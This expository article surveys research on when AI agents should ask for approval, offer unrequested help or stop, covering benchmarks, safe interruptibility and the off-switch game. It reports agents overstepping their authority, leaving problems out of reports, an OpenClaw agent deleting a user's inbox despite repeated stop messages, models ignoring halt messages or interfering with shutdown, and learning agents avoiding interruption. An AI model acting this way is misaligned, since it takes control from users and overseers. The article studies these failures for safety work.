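As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving its steps in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. In usage data from early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who trust the agent less stop using it.

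Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13 percent) and to ask for approval (11 percent). These figures don't measure whether it stopped at the right moments.

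### Asking before irreversible steps

An agent has reason to ask for approval before every irreversible action, and doing so should cause little approval fatigue because such actions are rare. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those would ask about once in 125 calls.

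The agent would have to recognize which actions are irreversible, however. Pochampally tested ten models on pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models, although nobody can take back a message that others have read. Some of the pairs on reversibility also differed in other ways, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

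Models may also be less careful when they act than these judgments suggest. Every model asked less often when it had to carry out the tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The version with tools didn't mention permission or show the proposed action, and either difference could explain the drop. In a separate test with explicit written rules, three of the models made the right choice at least 97 percent of the time. For the few actions that a developer can list in advance, a firm rule therefore seems safer than the model's judgment.

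Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a theorem about how rarely an agent can ask when a mistake could be permanent. In each round *t*, the agent sees a situation *s*ₜ and either chooses an action *a*ₜ or asks a mentor what to do. Let *μ*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) be the chance that the action avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent wants to maximize the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product

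∏ₜ *μ*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Small risks compound quickly in this product. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. The agent also can't learn the risks by trial and error, because it never observes *μ* and learns only from the mentor's answers.

If the mentor's behavior can follow any pattern, then in the worst case an agent must keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better under two main assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough for an ordinary online learning algorithm to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm that lets the agent ask in a smaller and smaller share of rounds, approaching zero as the number of rounds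 grows, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. Roughly, the agent asks when it has not seen the mentor take the action it is considering in a similar situation.

The theorem supports asking about unfamiliar situations and asking less as the agent gains experience. But its guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, and the mentor in the theorem answers every question immediately. A tired user who approves 95 percent of dangerous commands would give the agent little protection. The theorem also concerns long runs of similar decisions, so it guarantees little about an agent's first week in a new company.

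### Agents that overstep or leave problems out

Agents often fail to ask even when someone is available. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. In one scenario, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them while making the list. The tests comprised 6,864 runs across four models, three kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort. A simulated user was available throughout, and every task could be completed without exceeding the agent's authority.

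Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate was almost the same with more reasoning (19.1 percent) as with less (19.3 percent). It was not significantly lower when the action would cause direct harm (17.9 percent) than when it wouldn't (20.8 percent). The tasks came from known failures, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. They didn't assign agents to ask, though, and the limits may be easier to see in tasks that prompt a question. They also counted questions that came after the agent had already overstepped.

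The order of an agent's actions matters even when it only reads data. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in companies follow access rules. Of 1,115 violations in cases where the agent lacked permission, 78 percent were reads of a protected source before the agent had seen the relevant rule. About four in five of those reads came at the agent's first step. Waghmare and Sufi place read-only tool calls in their safest class, but an agent that has read a confidential file can't undo the disclosure by checking the rule afterwards.

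An agent can also fail to escalate by leaving a problem out of its report. For example, if an agent preparing the quarterly report can't open one region's sales file and doesn't say so, the user may approve the email to the board without knowing the total is incomplete.

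## Help that nobody asked for

A missing sales file affects the agent's own task, so the user would expect to hear about it. An agent may also notice something outside its task, such as an error in a formula the user has just typed. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as behavior that anticipates a user's needs, opportunities or problems and addresses them "without an explicit request". LookOut gave this kind of help when it offered to schedule meetings. The agent has to decide when to offer such help, because the user hasn't asked for it.

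### The assistance dilemma

If a teacher explains the next step early, the student finishes sooner but may learn less, because they didn't have to work it out. Koedinger and Aleven called this tradeoff the assistance dilemma in 2007. According to *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022), the dilemma concerns both the amount and the timing of help. Too much help leads to shallow learning, and too little leads to frustration and wasted time.

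Letting students ask for help when they want it doesn't solve the problem. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) describes students who avoid help that would benefit them and others who ask for help they don't need. It also cites an experiment with a chemistry tutor in which students learned more from a middle level of help than from fully worked examples or no help. Students can also abandon a tutor that holds back too much. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's guardrails when they had the option.

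The dilemma matters less when the user doesn't want to learn. Someone who needs a report by noon probably loses little if the agent supplies the formula.

### INT-BENCH

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called INT-BENCH to test how language models handle the dilemma. One model plays a student and solves a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. Another plays a teacher and reads that reasoning 50 characters at a time, about one short sentence. After each piece, the teacher either waits or steps in with a message. It can step in only once, and the student then continues from that point. In the "Oracle" condition, the teacher sees the whole solution, and whether the answer is correct, before deciding whether and where to step in.

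The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that solved 43 percent of the 1,500 problems without help. It solved 70 percent of the math problems, 45 percent of the code-debugging problems and 14 percent of the brain teasers. The teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The teachers stepped in on 90 percent of problems, on average 18 percent of the way through the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B typically stepped in before they had seen 100 characters. They stepped in on 98 and 100 percent, respectively, of the problems the student would have solved alone. Neither telling the teachers to step in only if truly necessary nor showing them longer pieces of text made much difference.

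With full information, the teachers stepped in on 54 percent of problems, close to the 57 percent that the student failed. They stepped in 56 percent of the way through on average, and almost never interrupted a student who was going to succeed. But the teachers already knew which answers were wrong, so this doesn't show good judgment about when a student needs help.

When teachers read the reasoning piece by piece, 25.5 percent of their interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4 percent did the reverse, for a net gain of 0.20 per intervention. With full information, the net gain was 0.30 and only 1.2 percent of interventions did harm. But teachers intervened on 90 percent of problems when reading piece by piece and 54 percent with full information, so the total gains were about 18 and 16 additional right answers per 100 problems. Full information reduced interruptions without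 increasing the total gain, so a developer who scored only right answers would see no reason to make the teacher wait.

The help didn't reliably change the student's accuracy on new problems in any subject. Teo and colleagues gave the student 100 new problems in each subject that required the same skills as earlier ones. Seeing the earlier problem with the teacher's help changed accuracy by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers. Seeing it without the help changed accuracy by −1, −3 and +3 points. The result is weak evidence that stepping in early harms learning, because this student may gain little from any single example and people need more than one problem to learn.

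The messages often gave away too much. On debugging problems, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after the message (a net gain of 0.24) than when it could keep reasoning (0.17). Teo and colleagues suggest that the student could often read the solution straight from the message.

Fifty people also played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers, half of them with full information. When reading piece by piece, people stepped in on 74 percent of puzzles, on average 74 percent of the way through. The models stepped in on 94 percent, on average 24 percent of the way through. People revealed the full solution in 5 percent of their messages, and the models did so in 14 percent.

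People interrupted less often than models when the student didn't need help, but they also left more failing attempts uncorrected. The student would have solved six of the 30 puzzles alone, and on those, people stepped in 37 percent of the time and models 72 percent. On the other 24, the overall rates imply that people stepped in about 83 percent of the time and models almost always, so people left about one in six of those attempts uncorrected.

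This comparison covers only one type of puzzle, and later help may work better for riddles than for debugging. The simulated student also can't become bored, annoyed or dependent on its teacher, and these risks are among the main reasons timing matters.

### Unrequested help for programmers

Experiments with programmers show that unrequested help can be useful and still annoy people. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students wrote code with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three versions that also made suggestions unprompted. The share of tests their code passed was 12 to 18 percent higher with the versions that made suggestions. Between 80 and 90 percent of students preferred the two versions that waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions. Only 47 percent preferred the version that waited 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at once, although test results were about 12 percent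 higher with it. Unlike the other versions, the ordinary assistant couldn't see the students' code, so some of the improvement may have come from that difference rather than from the unprompted suggestions.

All three versions treated a pause in typing as a chance to help, but the 18 participants in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) said that when they stopped typing for a while, they were usually thinking hard and wanted to try solving the problem themselves first. They engaged with 53 percent of 398 unprompted interventions, ignored 35 percent and found 12 percent disruptive. Offers worked better between steps, such as after the participant ran the program, which fits the earlier research on breakpoints.

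Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, found a similar pattern among 15 professional developers over five working days. The developers engaged with 52 percent of offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished set of changes). They engaged with 31 percent of offers made just after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62 percent. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed in content, and a developer who had just rejected the AI's edit may not have wanted another suggestion from it whenever it came.

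An assistant also has to work out what the developer is trying to do. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,246 developers for three days and asked models to infer their intentions from their actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best from the recordings alone and was right 13.6 percent of the time. An agent running on GPT-5.4 that could also search the code was right 35.6 percent of the time. These models are no longer the newest, but the study also found a problem with the simulated recordings that many developers of such assistants use. Simulated programmers acted about once a second, whereas real ones alternated between rapid bursts and pauses of tens of seconds. Training small models only on simulated recordings made them worse at predicting what real developers wanted.

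### PRISM's rule for when to speak

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, extend Horvitz's threshold to unrequested help by separating two probabilities. Let *p*_need be the probability that the user needs help and *p*_accept the probability that the user would accept an offer. An unwanted offer costs *C*_FA (for "false alarm") and a missed chance to help costs *C*_FN (for "false negative"). Speaking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*_accept)*C*_FA, and silence has an expected cost of *p*_need *p*_accept *C*_FN. Speaking is at least as good when

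*p*_accept ≥ *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *p*_need *C*_FN).

Suppose a missed chance is three times as bad as an unwanted offer. If the user is 90 percent likely to need help, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2.7) = 27 percent. If the user is 20 percent likely to need it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.6) = 63 percent. An agent that expects a 50 percent chance of acceptance should speak in the first case and stay silent in the second. When the estimated chance of acceptance is close to the threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding, which happened in about 11 percent of cases.

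ProactiveBench is a set of recorded activity in coding, writing and daily life. On this benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM made unwanted offers 22.9 percent of the times it spoke, compared with 50.2 percent for the previous specialized system. PRISM also raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 66.5 to 86.6.

But the previous system used an older model. PRISM's starting model already had a rate of 26.7 percent before PRISM's training, which improved it by less than four points. Recall changed more, rising from 74 to 99 percent, so the training did more to stop the model from missing chances to help than to make it offer help less often.

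The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. Before training, the model did worse with a threshold that varied with need (an F1 of 70.3) than with a fixed threshold of 50 percent (80.7). Extra reasoning doesn't always improve the estimates. *ProAgentBench* (2026) describes a model that correctly judged that a user browsing the web needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it inferred from the number of open tabs that the user might be overwhelmed, and wrongly decided to offer help.

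### How well current agents choose

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 400 simulated everyday scenarios, such as preparing for a trip. At various points in each scenario, the agent could do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of these responses. The table gives results for five of the ten models, as percentages of all their responses.

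| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Too late | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 6.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 55.1 |

The two best models were also the ones that most often did nothing. Across all ten models, 61 percent of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. But the researchers deliberately included moments before help was useful, so these rates don't show how often agents speak too soon in ordinary use. Silence was also often a mistake. Annotators disagreed with about a quarter of Gemini 3.8 Flash's decisions to do nothing (7.4/30.1).

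Better information helped agents more than simply preferring silence would. The annotators accepted 59 percent of alerts when the agent had read relevant files or records first, and 41 percent when it hadn't. This 18-point difference shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moment and adjusted for the model.

Some agents miss work that the user needs done. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) tested whether 17 models could find outstanding tasks in a simulated employee's messages and files and complete them. Overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed an average of 60 of the 120 tasks per run, while the strongest models found most tasks but made mistakes completing them.

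An agent can also put off unrequested work until the user is away, then present the result when the user returns. Oh and colleagues tested this kind of scheduling in simulations lasting seven to ten days. Claude Opus 5 correctly put urgent work first and deferred competing work in 52 percent of cases, and every other model scored below 20 percent. In a separate study, 30 people read descriptions of such situations. They accepted correct help only 27 percent of the time when it competed with their current work, but they accepted help prepared overnight 98 percent of the time, even though it needed corrections in the morning. The cases were hypothetical, and the overnight result applies only to help that isn't urgent.

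### Spoken conversation

In conversation, an agent may have only a fraction of a second to decide whether to speak. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) lists four skills it needs: staying silent when the user pauses mid-turn, replying promptly when the user finishes, adapting when the user interrupts, and giving short signals of attention like "mm-hm" without taking over. Full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak, are designed to do all four.

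Current models are much better at replying promptly than at staying silent. *D2* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen3-Omni-D2 replied after 99.2 percent of finished turns, with an average delay of about half a second, but stayed silent during only 21.3 percent of pauses in the middle of a turn. BayLing-Duplex stayed silent during 72.2 percent of those pauses but took 5.6 seconds to reply once the user had finished. A pause sounds much the same at first whether or not the speaker has more to say, so a system that replies faster has less evidence that the speaker has finished.

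*TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems on detecting when a speaker has finished or is interrupting. The best system detected 84.5 percent of finished turns, with a median delay of 0.37 seconds, and 94.5 percent of interruptions, with a median delay of 0.99 seconds. An assistant using it could therefore talk over the user for about a second before stopping.

Sometimes the assistant should be the one to interrupt. *Instruct-FD* (2026) notes that a benchmark called FLEXI tests this, mainly in cases involving safety.

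### Silence and missed warnings

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) argues that a coding agent should be judged by whether it raises the right point at the right time and otherwise stays silent, rather than by how often it acts. The evidence supports staying silent by default about minor improvements. A suggestion to tidy code is nearly as useful if it waits until the developer commits the code, and a student may learn more by finding the next step alone.

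Unwanted initiative can also make people less willing to rely on an agent later. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study read about an agent that had to ask before changing a user's calendar. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent made a correct change without asking, and rose by only 1.27 points when it went back to asking.

But developers can easily underestimate the harm an agent does by staying silent, because their software can record every suggestion a user dismisses but not the warnings it failed to give. One programmer in Kuo and colleagues' study learned from an unrequested review that loading a file might cause an error, a risk the programmer had missed while following the official instructions. Without the review, the usage data would not have shown that a warning was needed.

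PRISM's formula can suppress a serious warning if its weights are set for ordinary suggestions. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a script the user is about to run will delete live customer data. If a missed warning is weighted three times as heavily as an unwanted one, the agent should speak only if the user is at least 94 percent likely to accept the warning. If it is weighted 1,000 times as heavily, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. Fu and colleagues use the same weights throughout an interaction, although they note that missing a chance to help becomes worse near a deadline.

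Even with the right costs, the formula can fail when a user habitually dismisses warnings. If that user accepts only 2 percent of them, the agent stays silent about the script, even though the deletion would be just as harmful. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend safety rules that the formula can't override. These rules should cover only severe harm that the user still has time to prevent, since frequent warnings can cause the same fatigue as frequent approval requests.

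## When the agent is the one interrupted

A user can also interrupt the agent to stop it, correct it or change the task. An agent trained on rewards may learn to avoid interruptions, because being stopped often prevents it from earning a reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which matters more to its operator. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore averages 0.5, less than sorting them, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only meant to keep it dry. A robot that could reach its own stop button might instead learn to disable it.

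### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. During an interruption, a separate policy π^INT chooses the actions. It might back the robot away from a cliff or stop all movement. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the policy it follows after a history *h* is

INT_θ(π)(*a* | *h*) = *θ*ₜ*I*(*h*) π^INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − *θ*ₜ*I*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*).

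*I*(*h*) specifies when to interrupt, and *θ*ₜ limits how often the interruption takes effect. If *I* is 1 at the edge of a cliff and *θ*ₜ is 0.9, the interruption policy takes control there 90 percent of the time. Keeping *θ*ₜ below 1 lets the agent keep exploring while it learns, but *θ*ₜ must rise toward 1 so that interruptions eventually become reliable.

The ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for any *I* and π^INT, there is a suitable sequence of limits *θ*ₜ for which

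*V*^(π\*)(*h*ₜ) − *V*^π(*h*ₜ) → 0.

Here *h*ₜ is the agent's actual history, including past interruptions, and π\* is the best policy for the task without interruptions. Both values are calculated on the assumption that nobody will interrupt from time *t* onward. The agent therefore learns to act as if there will be no more interruptions, so it has no reason to prevent or seek them.

Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, already meets this condition. The agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. When the action brings a reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, the agent updates its estimate:

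*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The learning rate *α* determines how far the estimate moves, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in *s*′, so the update uses the best of them even if an interruption forces the agent to take a worse one. Being stopped in *s*′ therefore doesn't lower the estimated value of going there.

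Another method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action the agent takes next. If an interruption forces that action, the action's low value carries back to the previous step, and the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, *γ* is 0.5 and an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step by passing through a second state, for a total of 2. If interruptions remove the reward in the second state at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay put, while Q-learning still learns the better route.

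The remedy, Safe-Sarsa, changes only the update. It draws *a*′ from the agent's ordinary policy, even when an interruption has forced a different action.

These proofs assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily meet the condition. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the results for Q-learning and Sarsa don't carry over to today's agents.

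### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent ignores interruptions when it learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a positive reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility, but only the human knows the value *U* of the action the robot is considering. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

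A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Letting the human decide is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and the robot's gain over its best alternative is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This has the same form as the option value of delay in the old folder example, with the human's decision in place of the colleague's announcement. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

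For example, if the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot leaves the switch alone and lets the human decide, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an expected value of 6, which is 4 more than acting immediately.

The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth

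0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If the human errs 20 percent of the time, letting the human decide is worth 4, still better than acting. At 50 percent it is worth 1, which is worse than acting. The two options are equal at 40 percent, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that favors acting should let the human decide only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

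So the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for deferring to make sense. If the robot is 95 percent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9, and leaving the decision to a human who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 8.5. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and loses something if the human ever errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who errs less when more is at stake, allowing the action with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)). With *β* = 5, this human wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time and an action worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain is

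Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*),

where *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a human who responds to the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

In some cases the agent should keep control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent would apply the same reasoning to a competent adult, and some of the agents discussed earlier greatly overestimated their chances of success. Programming an agent to be less certain than its evidence warrants would help, but it would also make the agent less useful.

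The game also covers only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites experiments in which some language models interfered with shutdown to finish a task.

### Stopping well

An agent can accept an interruption and still stop badly. In the off-switch game, the human decides whether to switch the robot off before it starts the action, but a real agent may be halfway through one. Orseau and Armstrong raised a related problem about interruptions that an agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The agent should prepare its current tasks so that the shutdown does little harm, and they thought this problem might need a completely different solution.

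Munirathinam proposes a standard halt message. An agent that receives it should take only the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state, then report what it has done and why it stopped. Under *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, the agent should also hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the stop but carries on fails the test.

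If the user stops the quarterly report while the agent is overwriting the revenue sheet, the agent should leave the sheet readable, cancel the email it has scheduled to the board, and list the cells it has changed, because the user may not otherwise know what to undo.

Work that the agent has already sent to other software can keep running after the user stops the agent. A slow export, for example, might overwrite a file two minutes after the user pressed stop. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gives each version of a run the authority to publish output or change the application's state. When the user revises the task, the old version loses that authority, so its late results have no effect.

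Deleting the abandoned steps from the agent's context doesn't undo their effects on the outside world. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it may not even remove their influence on the model, because the server can keep intermediate calculations from text it has already processed. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these saved calculations changed a decision after the text was deleted.

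Users also interrupt agents to change the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding places on a map. About 60 percent of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with added requirements, completing 55 percent of the revised tasks, compared with 13 percent when it never received the update. Mistral Large 3 completed about 23 percent. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

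These results show that the models used the new information, but not how much its late arrival hurt their performance. Zou and colleagues designed the messages so that earlier progress remained valid, so the test provides little evidence about whether agents can undo work.

### Finishing a step or halting

Sometimes the safest response to a stop command is to finish the current step. If an agent is moving money between two accounts and halts after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money is in neither. Finishing is safer when the rest of the step is short and predictable, and when leaving it half done would be worse than completing it or never starting it. Finishing also must not cause what the person is trying to prevent. If the user pressed stop because the second account is the wrong one, the agent should return the money to the first.

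The archive from earlier is a harder case. An agent has relabelled 40 of 100 files when the user presses stop, so the archive is split between two labelling systems. Relabelling the other 60 would make it consistent, but the user has just told the agent to stop. The agent should finish writing the file it has open, report which files have new labels, and let the user choose whether to restore the old labels or continue.

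Developers can make many of these decisions before the agent starts. Database software already groups operations so that either all of them take effect or none do, which lets a stop fall before or after the group. The person who pressed stop should decide what happens to any longer task, because the agent may not know why they pressed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning, with milder options such as slowing or pausing the agent. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

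An agent could easily use the exception for unfinished steps as an excuse to keep going, by describing the whole rest of its task as one step. Claude Mythos 5 found similar reasons to continue in the security exercise described earlier. Under Munirathinam's standard, therefore, unfinished work is no reason to go on after a halt.

The stop itself is also evidence that something is wrong. Take an agent that is 90 percent sure its user wants the work finished. The user would press stop 90 percent of the time if the work were unwanted and 5 percent of the time if it were wanted. After a stop, the probability that the work is wanted falls to

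(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/3.

An agent that still relies on its original 90 percent confidence after the user presses stop is ignoring what the user has just told it. But stopping shouldn't depend on the agent recalculating its confidence, because an agent that is too sure of itself, or that assumes people press stop by accident, will get the wrong answer.

### The deleted inbox

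In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software she had installed on a Mac mini at home. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

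Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing, wrote "Do not do that", told it to stop and not do anything, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She had to run to the computer and kill the processes there.

Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the OpenClaw agent deleted the Meta executive's entire inbox. In a message that appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had moved hundreds of emails to the trash or archived them.

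According to Yue, her inbox was too large for the agent's context, so OpenClaw replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary (a process called compaction) that left out her instruction to wait. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in its context while it was deleting emails. She had also removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

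Compaction explains the missing approval but not why four messages failed to stop the agent, which may be partly due to how the software handled them. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw, but none of her messages was just that word. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also recognizes "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as commands to stop. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, an ordinary message doesn't interrupt a tool call in progress, and in some modes it waits until the whole run ends. If the February version worked the same way, the model may not have received some of her messages in time.

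An agent may also read a stop message and continue. Munirathinam sent halt messages to agents that were checking a server's disk space and memory. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. When the message appeared in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but finished the task first. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the message appeared in a command's output. These models are old, and agents have some reason to distrust orders in command output, because attackers can plant them there.

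Munirathinam then tested six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. The models stopped in 23 percent of runs when the message only asked them to stop. A program outside the model that ended the run as soon as it detected the message worked in all 120 runs. Its design guarantees this, so the result confirms that the program works but isn't evidence about the models' behavior.

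A forced stop can leave a step half done, so the software could first send the agent a request to stop, give it a few seconds to reach a safe state, and then end the run whether or not the agent has finished.

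## Measuring whether the timing was right

Researchers can easily check whether an agent stopped when its user told it to, but it's harder to check whether it asked a question or gave a warning at the right moment. They can compare the agent's timing with the moments people would have chosen, measure whether the timing improved the result, or add up the total resources the task used, including the user's time.

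These standards can give different results. Suppose an agent preparing the quarterly report asks about fiscal quarters at step 20, rebuilds its table and delivers a correct report. It scores perfectly on outcome, but a person who would have asked at step 2 would mark the question as late. The total loss depends on how long the rebuilding took. If it took forty seconds, the user may have lost nothing.

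### Agreement with human judges

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested how well people agree on when to intervene. Three annotators read the record of a Claude agent fixing a bug in an astronomy library. For each of the agent's 56 actions, they marked whether someone should have stepped in to make it pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what confused it. All three worked from the same written instructions, which said interventions should be rare.

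The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action got a flag from all three, and only six got a flag from two.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 56 actions. Three annotators make three pairs, and two of those pairs conflict on each disputed action, so the observed disagreement is *D*ₒ = (23 × 2)/(56 × 3) = 0.274. If the 29 flags had fallen at random among the 168 judgments, the expected disagreement would have been (2 × 29 × 139)/(168 × 167) = 0.287. Alpha is therefore 0.047, barely above chance and far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

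Raw agreement would have looked much better, because the first two annotators agreed on 48 of the 56 actions. But for 45 of those 48, they agreed that nobody needed to step in.

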